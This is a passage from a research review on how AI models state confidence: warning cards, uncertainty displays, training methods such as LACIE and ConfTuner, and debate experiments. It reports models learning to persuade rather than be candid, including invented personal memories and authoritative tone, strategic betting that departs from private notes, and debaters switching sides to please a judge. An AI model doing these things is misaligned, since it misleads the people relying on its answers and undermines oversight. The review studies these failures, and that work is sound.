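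The cards lowered average trust in the models from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale (p < 0.001), and the health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones. The cards did not significantly change people's confidence in deciding when to rely on a model, which averaged 3.97 with the short disclaimer and 3.85 with the cards (p = 0.227). In their comments, many participants wrote that they should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how.

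This measure of confidence was a single question about how people felt. Zhou, Tu and colleagues did not ask anyone to tell right answers from wrong ones, so the experiment can't show whether the cards improved that ability. Probability theory gives a reason why they could not do so directly. When a judge sees a warning next to an answer, the odds that the answer is right should become

odds(right | warning) = odds(right) × P(warning | right) / P(warning | wrong)

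If every answer carries the warning, both probabilities on the right are 1 and the odds do not change. The warning's AUC is 0.5 because every pair of answers is tied. Kim's random hedges also leave the odds unchanged, since they were equally likely to appear on right and wrong answers.

A general warning can still correct a judge who overestimates the model's overall accuracy. Under the earlier payoffs, a judge loses three points for accepting a wrong answer. If he thinks one of the invented models is nearly always right, he accepts everything and loses 20 points overall. If a warning lowers his estimate to the true 70%, he rejects everything and loses nothing, but he also misses the points he could earn by using Model B's confidence in each answer to decide which to accept.

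A warning can also change which answers a judge accepts if the judge has other evidence about them. It makes every answer seem less likely to be right, so the ones that already looked doubtful fall below the judge's threshold for acceptance. But it doesn't change how the answers rank against each other, so any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones comes from the other evidence.

General warnings may be more useful before people ask a question. After reading the cards, people less strongly preferred a language model over ordinary web search for medical questions and for advice on living with an impairment, but not for emotional companionship. The warning may therefore have helped them decide what to ask a model, which is separate from deciding whether to accept a particular reply.

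### When a display takes the place of checking

People who saw the relation-level diagram checked outside sources less often. They clicked on a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the baseline group, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Both differences were significant. People who saw the diagram were also more likely to report basing their answer on the AI. Villavicencio and colleagues call this "internal verification", meaning that people examined the diagram instead of an outside source.

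People with the diagram searched on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right. The baseline group averaged 34% across all questions, so the drop in searches seems to have come mostly from right answers, where a search was least needed. Link clicks fell more than searches did, and stayed below the baseline average even when the AI was wrong. Accuracy hardly changed, but the experiment can't show whether the lost checks would have achieved little or the diagram made up for them.

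An outside source is better evidence than such a diagram because it is less likely to contain the same errors as the model's answer. GPT-4o mini produced the answer, the arguments and the percentages, so the same error can affect all three.

Model B's stated confidence helps a reader more as a guide to which answers to check than as a substitute for checking. If looking up an answer always reveals the truth, a reader who checks only the 40 doubtful answers and accepts the 60 confident ones judges 94 of the 100 correctly, missing only the six errors among the confident answers. A reader who instead rejects the doubtful answers without checking them judges only 78 correctly. A reader who took Model C's percentages at face value would have no reason to check anything.

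Real checks are less reliable than this. Nearly everyone in Kim's group without AI searched the web, and they still got a quarter of the answers wrong. One of Villavicencio's participants reported checking carefully and being very confident, but was right only half the time.

An unhedged answer can discourage checking even without a confidence display. In Kim's experiment, 93% of people without AI reported searching the internet for a typical question, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged replies. A useful display would counteract this by showing readers what to check. One question in Villavicencio's experiment was whether the US drug regulator had approved spironolactone for acne. The model wrongly answered yes, and the whole-answer display put its uncertainty at 55%. That gave readers a reason to check but didn't identify the doubtful claim. One source listed under the reply was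 titled "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne", and "off-label" means the regulator has not approved the drug for that use.

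## Training models to state confidence a reader can use

The displays in the medical experiments could show only the confidence the models already produced. A developer can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately, but must first decide what to reward. Researchers have tried rewarding stated probabilities that match the model's correctness, text from which readers make good forecasts, and wording that leads listeners to accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

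### What a reward for right answers leaves out

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model answers each question several times, a program gives every answer a score called the reward, and training makes the better-rewarded replies more likely. In the usual set-up the reward is simply

R = y

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The stated confidence doesn't appear in it. If the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.3 whether the model states 30%, 100% or no confidence at all. Replying "I don't know" earns zero. Training therefore favours a guess over an admission of ignorance and gives the model no reason to report doubt.

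Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this reward to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to guess. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, but its stated confidence had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, the same as its error rate. It would have had the same AUC, ECE and Brier score if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer.

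### Rewarding an accurate probability

To give the model a reason to report doubt, Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty for the stated confidence q:

R = y − (q − y)²

If the answer has chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p² − (q − p)²

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model's average reward is 0.36 when it states 60% confidence and 0.20 when it states 100%. Stating the true probability p gives an average reward of p², which rises with p, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

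The Brier penalty would not work alone. An answer with a 60% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 60% receives an average penalty of 0.24, while an absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0% receives none, so a model could avoid the penalty by deliberately answering wrong. Adding the reward for right answers solves this problem for the Brier penalty but not for every proper scoring rule. For a stated confidence q, the logarithmic score adds log q when the answer is right and log(1 − q) when it is wrong. If this score replaced the Brier penalty, the 60% answer would score −0.07 on average, still less than the zero for an absurd answer. This happens because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues show that bounded proper scoring rules avoid the problem if the reward for a right answer is large enough.

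| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUC | Six other question sets: accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward almost removed the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy, but it did less to help the model's stated confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. The model's Brier score was 0.21, and it would have been 0.235 if the model had stated 62.1% every time. Some of the separation on HotpotQA may come from detecting that a paragraph was missing, which a judge with the same paragraphs could also do. Missing paragraphs can't explain the AUC of 0.68 on the other question sets. That figure is an average over the sets, so it doesn't depend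 on telling easy subjects from hard ones.

The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but the reward reduced calibration error more than the analysis did. Asking the conventionally trained model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the Brier penalty reached 0.09 without any analysis.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, pursue the same aim without reinforcement learning. After the model has answered, they read off the probability πᵢ that it assigns to each whole number i from 0 to 100 as its statement of confidence. They then adjust the model to reduce

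loss = Σ πᵢ · (y − i/100)²

If a model puts 70% of its probability on "90" and 30% on "40", the loss is about 0.62 when its answer is wrong and 0.12 when it is right. Over many questions, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to the model's true chance of being right. The method needs only one answer per question and a record of whether it was right. Training on 2,000 HotpotQA questions took four minutes on four graphics processors.

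On HotpotQA, ConfTuner lowered the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.480 to 0.041, but that of Qwen2.5-7B only from 0.631 to 0.421. Both models became moderately better at sorting right answers from wrong ones, with average AUC over five question sets rising from 0.59 to 0.67 for Llama and from 0.62 to 0.69 for Qwen. Li and colleagues also trained the Llama model to rate GPT-4o's answers. Its ratings had an average AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence, so the most useful confidence statement may come from a model other than the one that answered.

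### Rewarding the reader's forecast

Because one percentage can't cover every claim in a long reply, Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, moved the target from the model's statement to the reader's beliefs. They call a text linguistically calibrated if people who rely on it make calibrated forecasts. A model writes a paragraph z on some topic, and a reader later uses it to answer a related question x by giving a probability to each possible answer. If f(y | x, z) is the probability that the reader gives to the true answer y, the reward is

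R = log f(y | x, z)

Suppose the model has good reason to think that a disease is A with 60% probability and B with 40%. If it writes that the disease is certainly A, and a reader then gives A 99% and B 1%, the expected reward is

0.6 · log 0.99 + 0.4 · log 0.01 = −1.85

If the paragraph conveys the doubt and the reader gives probabilities of 60% and 40%, the expected reward is −0.67. The logarithmic score is safe here because the question fixes the true answer. A model would gain nothing by naming an absurd disease with 0% confidence, since that would not raise the probability the reader gives to the true disease.

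Reinforcement learning can reward expressions of doubt only if the model produces some, so Band and colleagues first taught Llama 2 7B to express doubt. They had it write several paragraphs on each topic, then used Claude 2 to merge them into one paragraph with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. They trained Llama to imitate the merged paragraphs before starting reinforcement learning. Human readers would have been too slow for this stage, so the researchers used two small models instead, one to list the answers a paragraph suggested and the other to give each answer a probability.

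The researchers then had people read the models' paragraphs and make forecasts on trivia questions. Readers of the linguistically calibrated model were correct 60.1% of the time and had an ECE of 0.116. Readers of a comparison model trained only to be factually right were correct 59.6% of the time and had an ECE of 0.404. That ECE equals their error rate, as it would if they had been certain of every answer.

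This is strong evidence that people can understand the trained model's statements, but weaker evidence that they would act on them. The instructions told readers to ignore what they already knew, and many of the statements were plain percentages, so a careful participant could do well by copying the number. Villavicencio's participants weren't told to ignore their own knowledge, and informative percentages didn't make them more accurate. Band and colleagues measured calibration rather than AUC, although their plots show that readers' confidence varied widely and rose with their accuracy.

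### Rewarding the listener's verdict

A judge who must accept or reject an answer doesn't need an exact probability. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, accordingly rewarded wording that leads to the correct verdict. They had Mistral-7B answer 10,000 trivia questions ten times each and express its confidence in its own words. A second copy of the model played the listener and gave a probability of accepting each reply. The researchers deleted the answer itself from the text, so the listener had to rely on the wording. They counted a probability above 0.66 as acceptance and ranked replies to the same question in this order:

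right and accepted = wrong and rejected > right and rejected > wrong and accepted

Direct preference optimisation, a standard training method, then compares pairs of replies and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. For each pair it reduces

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(better) / π₀(better)) − log(π(worse) / π₀(worse))])

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a reply, π₀ is the probability it assigned before training, β sets the weight of the comparison, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

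Suppose the listener accepts a wrong answer with probability 0.90 when the reply sounds confident and 0.40 when it contains a hedge. The hedged reply ranks higher because the listener rejects it. With β = 1, the loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.22 once training has doubled the probability of the hedged reply and halved that of the confident one. For a right answer, the confident reply ranks higher. Acceptance at 0.67 counts the same as acceptance at 0.99, so the model learns to sort answers at one cut-off but not to express finer degrees of confidence.

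In the human test, five people accepted or rejected replies the model gave to 100 trivia questions before and after training. The researchers dropped the questions the participants knew the answer to.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 of 37 | 7 of 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |
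| Correct verdicts | 41 of 79 (52%) | 54 of 78 (69%) |

Training nearly halved the number of wrong answers that people accepted (p < 0.05), though they also accepted one fewer right answer. This training result bears most directly on whether stated confidence can help a judge, but it rests on five people and one small model. Part of the gain may come from replies that give no answer. In a separate automatic test, the model declined to answer a quarter of the questions after training, up from under 1% before. If the human test included such replies, people could easily reject them. The human test also did not include a model trained only to prefer right answers. With the simulated listener, such training raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.58, while LACIE raised it to 0.74.

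### Too few examples of low confidence

Several later methods have gone back to rewarding numerical confidence. Li and colleagues retrained LACIE as a comparison for ConfTuner and got an average AUC of 0.62 with Llama, against ConfTuner's 0.67. But they scored both methods on percentages the models were asked to state, which LACIE's ranking doesn't reward directly, so the result doesn't settle which method would serve a listener better. A more basic obstacle, reported in work from 2026, is that models often have too few examples of low confidence to learn from.

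In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) followed a preregistered plan to train a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to state its confidence. The original model gave near-maximum confidence to 98% of its answers, with an AUC of 0.554. Cacioli asked it each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and turned the number of right answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. The model was then trained to give its most frequent answer together with that target. To avoid teaching it mistakes, the plan kept only questions on which the most frequent answer was right. After training, the model's AUC fell to 0.509 and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the registered rules required the study to stop.

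The filter had caused the failure. Nearly all of the 1,107 questions that passed it had a target of 95%, so the model could do well in training by always giving 95%. Cacioli then trained a model without the filter, outside the registered plan. The AUC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at chance. The new model almost always gave either 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it gave 5% and 77% of the time when it gave 95%. Its accuracy again fell to about 50%. Accuracy had fallen by the same amount with the filter, so the wrong answers in the training set can't be the main reason for the drop.

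Even this crude signal can help a judge. Under the earlier payoffs (one point for accepting a right answer, minus three for a wrong one), a judge who accepted all the original model's answers would lose 712 points per 1,000 questions, while one who accepted only the new model's 95% answers would gain 42. But no test planned in advance has checked this improvement, which comes from a single training run, and on a different exam the AUC was only 0.616. The published difference in AUC (0.168) also doesn't match the two published values, which differ by 0.220. Cacioli calls the training targets self-consistency, but they count right answers, which requires an answer key, unlike the agreement among replies that Xiong and colleagues measured.

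The same shortage affects reinforcement learning. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, use "confidence prior" for the spread of confidence values that a model states before such training begins. In three reasoning models, fewer than 5% of replies stated confidence below 50%, and the concentration at high values extended to wrong answers. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces, so it has little low confidence to work with. If the model states confidence value i with probability πᵢ, training pushes it towards that value with strength

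πᵢ · (uᵢ − U)

where uᵢ is the expected reward for stating that value and U is the model's average reward.

The Brier penalty pushes a model only weakly towards a confidence level it rarely states. For example, if an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model says "95%" in 99 replies out of 100 and "30%" in the other, the push towards "30%" has a strength of about 0.004. If the model used both numbers equally often, the strength would be 0.106, about 25 times as much. ConfTuner's loss has the same mathematical form, so a weak push could be one reason it corrected Qwen so much less than Llama.

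Wang and colleagues' remedy is to prepare the model by imitation before reinforcement learning starts. In imitation, training raises the probability of the number in the example, however rarely the model would have produced it. They sample 50 answers to each question and set the target for each answer halfway between the success rate on that question and the answer's own correctness:

target = ½ · (share of right answers) + ½ · y

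If 20 of a model's 50 answers to a question are right, each right answer gets a target of 70% and each wrong one 20%. The average target still matches the true success rate of 40%, but the model also learns to distinguish between its answers. The researchers use equal numbers of examples for every target value. They train the model to imitate the confidence in every example but the reasoning only in examples with right answers, so they can keep the low-confidence examples that Cacioli's filter removed.

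| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: ECE | AUC | General questions: ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Preparation, then Brier penalty | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The Brier penalty helped considerably even without preparation, so a narrow range of starting values makes this kind of training less effective but doesn't stop it from working. Preparation improved calibration and sorting for all five reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried. On general questions, unlike the mathematics used in training, preparation mainly improved calibration, and it raised the AUC by only 0.02 with the Brier penalty.

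### Learning to be believed

Band et al. and Stengel-Eskin et al. tested their methods on people. The studies led by Damani, Li, Cacioli and Wang used only models, and when ConfTuner expressed doubt in words, GPT-4o converted the words into percentages.

The two methods tested on people still relied on simulated readers during training, and a simulated reader may respond differently from a person. LACIE's simulated listener accepted 76% of right answers before training and 55% afterwards, while people accepted 84% and 81%. The simulation therefore exaggerated the drop in accepted right answers, but another simulation could miss a phrase that misleads people. A single simulated listener also interprets hedges in only one way, while the bilingual readers Rathi and colleagues studied relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English.

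A model trained on whether listeners believe it may also learn to persuade them instead of being candid. After LACIE training, the model hedged more and admitted more often that it didn't know, but when it was right it also added more detail and sounded more authoritative. Asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it answered "December" with 100% confidence and explained, "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that models supported their answers with invented memories, such as having seen a film in the cinema. LACIE's ranking doesn't consider whether such details are true, so a right answer supported by an invented memory counts as a success if the listener accepts it.

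Persuasive wording doesn't harm judges' verdicts if it appears only with right answers, like the calibrated Marvin's emphatic phrases. But when the model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, an authoritative tone and added detail will make the wrong answers more convincing too, as the extra length of GPT-3.5's explanations did. People still accepted 17 of the 41 wrong answers from the LACIE-trained model, and the experiment can't show how many they accepted because of the new tone. Rewarding the model for stating an accurate confidence number avoids this problem, because the reward doesn't depend on a listener's approval.

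What keeps LACIE from rewarding persuasion outright is the answer key. Without one, a developer could score a reply only by the listener's verdict, and the ranking would shrink to

accepted > rejected

The best policy would then be to sound certain every time. The other methods also need known answers, so for oversight a developer would have to train on questions people can check and rely on the calibration carrying over to questions they can't. In existing tests, it carries over only partly. Damani's model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 on questions like those in its training and 0.21 on others. Using a simulated reader, Band and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.108 on trivia and 0.342 on biomedical questions, where a wrong answer that sounds certain could do more damage.

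## Models that state confidence while debating

After LACIE training rewarded a model for being believed, it supported some of its answers with invented memories. A debater's whole task is to be believed. If both debaters also state their confidence, the judge can compare the two numbers, but this helps only if the debater with the right answer tends to state the higher one.

### Bets on winning

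Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate six policy motions, such as whether voters in US states should be able to recall their governors. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each debate had an opening round, a rebuttal round and a closing round. Both models wrote their speeches for a round at the same time, so each had read the earlier rounds but not its opponent's latest speech. After every speech, each model bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning and explained the bet in a private note.

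The researchers ran 60 debates in each of four configurations. In one, different models debated each other. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself and was told so. In one of these three, the researchers also told the model that its chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in another they showed each side's bets to its opponent.

| | Different models | Copies | Copies, told the odds are 50% | Copies, bets visible |
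|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average bet after opening | 72.9% | 64.1% | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Average bet after rebuttal | 77.7% | 69.1% | 55.8% | 69.4% |
| Average bet after closing | 83.3% | 75.2% | 57.1% | 74.2% |
| Both sides ended above 75% | 61.7% | 35.0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Both sides ended above 50% | 100% | 95.0% | 61.7% | 93.3% |

The last row is the sum of the categories in the published breakdown. Over all 240 debates, the total is 87.5%. Prasad and Nguyen report 61.7%, which excludes debates where one side ended above 75% confidence and the other between 51% and 75%.

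Overconfidence can be measured in this experiment without a judge. Exactly one side wins each debate, so the bets of both sides, averaged over many debates, should come to 50% in every round. When different models debated, the closing bets averaged 83%. Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both sides to be above 75%. That is slightly too strong for a single debate. Each model bets without having seen its opponent's latest speech, so both may have reason to think their own speech went well, but this can't justify such a high average over many debates.

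The rise from round to round is an error for the same reason. A strong argument should raise one side's chances by as much as it lowers the other's, so calibrated bets would not rise on average. In debates between different models, nine of the ten models bet significantly more at the end than at the beginning. Gemma 3 27B went from 68% to 88%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed at about 65%. Prasad and Nguyen found no sign that reasoning models did better, although such models had been better calibrated on factual questions. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had the highest average closing bet, at 93%.

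Telling the models that the odds were even corrected their average opening bet but did not fully stop the rise. o3-mini bet exactly 50% in every opening and closing round, while GPT-4o mini went from 57% to 66%. In another test, the researchers did not tell the models the odds but asked them to consider why their opponent, a copy of the same model, might win. The average bet still started too high, at 67%, but it rose only 3 points, to 70%, compared with 11 points in ordinary debates between copies.

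### Bets that the opponent can see

Making the bets visible seems to have changed very little. The average opening bet was 63.5% when bets were visible and 64.1% when they were private (p = 0.71), and bets rose by about 11 points over the debate in both cases.

This comparison is somewhat uncertain because the paper describes the visible-bet instructions in two ways. According to the main text, they only implied that the odds were even, but the version in the appendix gives the chance of winning as exactly 50%. If the models received the appendix version, their bets should be compared with the private bets of models that were told the odds, and visibility would have raised the average opening bet by 13.5 points. The results for individual models fit the main text better. For example, o3-mini always opened with a bet of 50% when it was told the odds and bet in private, but its opening bet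 averaged 72% when bets were visible and 70% in the ordinary debates between copies.

Prasad and Nguyen also used Gemini 2.0 Flash to compare each bet with the model's private note. Among notes that contained a numerical estimate, 20.4% disagreed with the bet when bets were visible and 17.6% when bets were private. The researchers see this as a sign of strategic betting in public. The difference is small, and it disappears when notes without numbers are included. About 86% of all bets then matched the notes, whether bets were visible or private.

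Some models did bet strategically. One wrote that the debate was very close and that it would bet a little above 50 to show confidence. Another reasoned that its copy would bet high, so it should bet the maximum to win the most. The stakes may have encouraged this. As described to Gemini, the winner gets its own bet back and takes the opponent's, while the loser forfeits its bet. A model with chance p of winning, its own bet b and an opponent's bet c would then expect to gain

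p · c − (1 − p) · b

which is highest when b is zero, whatever p is. The wording could also mean that the winner is paid the amount of its own bet on top of the opponent's. The expected gain is then

p · c + (2p − 1) · b

and the best bet is 100 whenever p is above one half. Neither version rewards a model for stating p, so the bets are not a clean measure of belief. Still, 94% of the bets matched the private notes when different models debated, which suggests that strategy explains only a small part of the overconfidence.

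### Winning and being right

A bet on winning is also a different thing from confidence in an answer. The policy motions have no right answer to compare the bets with. Even on a factual question, a debater might be sure that its assigned answer is wrong and still expect to win. Suppose the debater's answer has chance a of being right and the judge picks the right answer with probability h, whichever side it is on. The debater's chance of winning is

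P(win) = a · h + (1 − a) · (1 − h)

A debater's honest bet is a forecast of the judge's verdict, and it equals the chance that the debater's answer is right only if the judge is perfect. With a judge who is right 70% of the time, a debater that gives its own answer a 20% chance of being right should bet 38% that the judge will pick it, and a debater that is certain of its answer should bet 70%. Both bets move closer to 50% as the judge becomes less reliable, so honest bets give the judge the least information when the judge most needs help.

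The experiment did not test whether the bets would help a judge, because the six AI judges read the debates between different models with the bets removed. The judges were unanimous on only 23 of the 60 debates and favoured the side opposing the motion in 72%, so Prasad and Nguyen did not rely on their verdicts. The experiment therefore provides no reliable evidence on whether the model that bet more had argued better.

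The level of the bets would give a judge little information. If both sides state 83%, their average Brier score is 0.36 whoever wins, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by both stating 50%. A reward that penalized debaters for worse Brier scores would give them a reason to lower their bets, but nothing in an ordinary debate does so.

### Whether belief shows in the arguments

A judge who can't trust a debater's stated confidence might still notice that a model argues less convincingly for something it doesn't believe. The case for debate partly depends on this, since it assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*.

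The researchers asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and took each model's most frequent answer as that model's belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped those on which any model changed its answer, which left 145 of 300. In the main debates, every pair of models argued each question twice, switching sides the second time. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, chose the winner.

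The researchers measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, a chess system in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed. The same was true in consultancy, where a single model tried to persuade the judge. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

A separate comparison, however, favored arguments against a model's belief. GPT-5 read pairs of arguments that the same model had written on the same question, one for its belief and one against it, without knowing which was which. It tended to rate the arguments against the belief as clearer and more relevant, and found that they cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments,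 as lying does in people, but they doubt that this comparison with people holds for models.

A simpler explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' beliefs. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side of a question in about 85% of its verdicts, regardless of which models were debating or which one argued that side. Carro and colleagues suspect that its own views played a large part. If most models lean the same way on a dilemma, a debater arguing for its belief is usually also arguing for the judge's, and will win more often even with weaker arguments. Having the models swap sides doesn't remove this advantage, because it comes from the side being argued. This would explain both results even if believing a position doesn't make a model more persuasive.

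A human judge who preferred the clearer argument with more evidence would have leaned towards the position the debater did not believe. The study can't show whether more persuasive arguments are more likely to be true, because its questions have no agreed answers.

A model's choice of side was no better as a sign of belief. The researchers let models pick a side on these moral questions after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with them. A model that opposed revenge, for instance, read that its judge was vindictive. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely switched without such a description. This matters for open consultancy, where a judge might assume that the consultant has chosen the answer it thinks is right.

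### ConfMAD

Other researchers use debate to make the models themselves more accurate. In these systems, usually called multi-agent debate, several models answer a question without being assigned a side, read one another's answers, and revise their own.

In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi (2025) added confidence scores to multi-agent debate and called the resulting system ConfMAD. GPT-4o mini debated either Llama 3.1 70B or Microsoft's Phi-4. Each model first answered alone, giving its reasons, an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. In each of two further rounds, GPT-4o mini read everything written so far and replied, then its partner did the same. The system took the final answer of whichever model was more confident, and chose at random if they were tied.

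Each model updates its answer by following instructions rather than a formula. It must pay special attention to the confidence scores, examine an answer more closely if its score is low, and then argue and answer again. In one published example, GPT-4o mini answered that excavations of an early Chinese culture had found beans, millet and maize, with a score of 71. Llama chose millet, cabbage and rice, with a score of 85, and pointed out that maize comes from the Americas. GPT-4o mini switched, citing both the argument and the scores, so we can't tell from this example which of them changed its answer. In the last round, it said Llama's score was 92, although the scores it had been shown were 85 and 84.

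The researchers took confidence either from the model's statement or from the token probabilities of its answer. They then calibrated the scores before the other model saw them. The method that worked most reliably was Platt scaling, which converts a raw score s into

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(A·s + B))

where A and B are numbers fitted to each model's answers on separate questions with known answers. With A = 4 and B = −3, for example, a stated 95% becomes 69% and a stated 80% becomes 55%. As long as A is positive, this keeps one model's scores in the same order, so it doesn't help to separate that model's right answers from its wrong ones. But it can change which of two models has the higher score. If one model says 95% about everything and another says 80% about answers that are usually right, only calibrated scores allow a fair comparison.

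Lin and Hooi tested ConfMAD on long arithmetic problems (BIGGSM), a mixture of reasoning tasks (Big-Bench Hard), exam questions (MMLU) and competition mathematics (MATH). For ConfMAD, the table gives accuracy when the models' stated confidence is adjusted by Platt scaling. "Ordinary debate" is the same procedure without confidence, and "assigned sides" is an earlier method in which one model must oppose the other's answer.

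| | Better model alone | Ordinary debate | Assigned sides | ConfMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Llama: BIGGSM | 62.8% | 62.1% | 59.3% | 65.5% |
| With Llama: Big-Bench Hard | 71.8% | 73.0% | 65.4% | 76.7% |
| With Llama: MMLU | 82.0% | 78.3% | 74.7% | 83.1% |
| With Llama: MATH | 60.0% | 69.3% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| With Phi: BIGGSM | 76.0% | 69.3% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| With Phi: Big-Bench Hard | 71.8% | 73.8% | 66.9% | 78.1% |
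| With Phi: MMLU | 78.2% | 80.5% | 76.6% | 83.4% |
| With Phi: MATH | 73.0% | 75.5% | 74.4% | 78.4% |

ConfMAD was 3 to 5 points more accurate than ordinary debate on every benchmark. The comparison slightly favours ConfMAD, because ordinary debate ends in a majority vote, and when only two models vote and they disagree, the answer is chosen at random. But most of the gain came from better answers before the final choice. On MMLU with Llama, the two models' final answers were right 78.3% of the time on average without confidence and 82.1% with it. Choosing the more confident model's answer then raised accuracy to 83.1%.

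### Which of two models is more confident

Lin and Hooi also used their ConfMAD results to study a problem close to the judge's. They took the questions on which one model was right, the other was wrong and their confidence scores differed, and counted how often the right model had the higher score. This measure is like an AUC that only compares answers to the same question, so giving higher scores on easy questions than on hard ones doesn't raise it.

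Before either model had read the other's answer, the model that was right had the higher raw stated confidence in 1,031 of 2,019 cases (51%) across all benchmarks and both pairs of models, hardly better than chance. After Platt scaling, it had the higher score in 1,595 of 2,352 cases (68%). Some of this gain probably comes from information about the models rather than their answers, because calibration lowers all the scores of a model that is weak on a given benchmark. A judge who knew which model was usually better could get that part of the benefit without any stated confidence.

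Even without calibration, stating confidence raised accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons with ordinary debate. The average gain across all eight was about 2.4 points, and calibration added only about 1.2 more. If the raw scores hardly showed which model was right, the information in them can't easily explain the gain. Some of it may have come from the instructions to re-examine doubtful answers, which were missing from the version without confidence. Debates with the same instructions but meaningless scores would show how much the instructions contributed.

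### Training models to use one another's confidence

Instructions alone do not ensure that a model gives another model's confidence the right weight. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models to state accurate confidence and to use the confidence of others. They call this confidence-modulated debate.

The starting point is an earlier theoretical result about why debate between copies of one model often fails to beat a simple vote. In this theory, each copy keeps a count for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. After each round, it reads the other replies and adds one to an answer's count for each reply that gives that answer. Suppose a copy has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. If three of the next five replies give the right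 answer and two give the wrong one, the counts become 6 and 4, and the belief is still 60%. Chance can move the belief up or down in a particular debate, but on average it stays where it began, which makes it what mathematicians call a martingale.

Confidence changes this if each reply adds its confidence to the count instead of one. If the three right replies carry a confidence of 0.8 and the two wrong ones 0.5, the counts become 5.4 and 3.0, and the belief in the right answer rises to 64%. Assuming that more confident answers are more likely to be right, Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of update raises the expected belief in the right answer. If the wrong replies had 0.8 and the right ones 0.5, the belief would fall to 56%.

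The actual models don't keep counts. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B answer a question, each giving a confidence score from 0 to 10, and then read all the replies and answer again, for five rounds in total. A majority vote decides the outcome. During training by reinforcement learning, the reward for a reply is

R = λ₁ · z + λ₂ · k · [z · log w + (1 − z) · log(1 − w)]

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, w is the score converted to a probability, k is a scaling constant, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between accuracy and calibration. The part in square brackets is the logarithmic score. Because the lowest and highest scores are converted to probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, the penalty has a limit, unlike that of the ordinary logarithmic score. Nothing in the reward refers to the other copies' confidence. A copy learns to use it only because doing so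 helps it to be right.

The researchers trained the models on GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text) and MMLU. They used GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions) only for testing.

| | Qwen: vote | Ordinary debate | With confidence | Llama: vote | Ordinary debate | With confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
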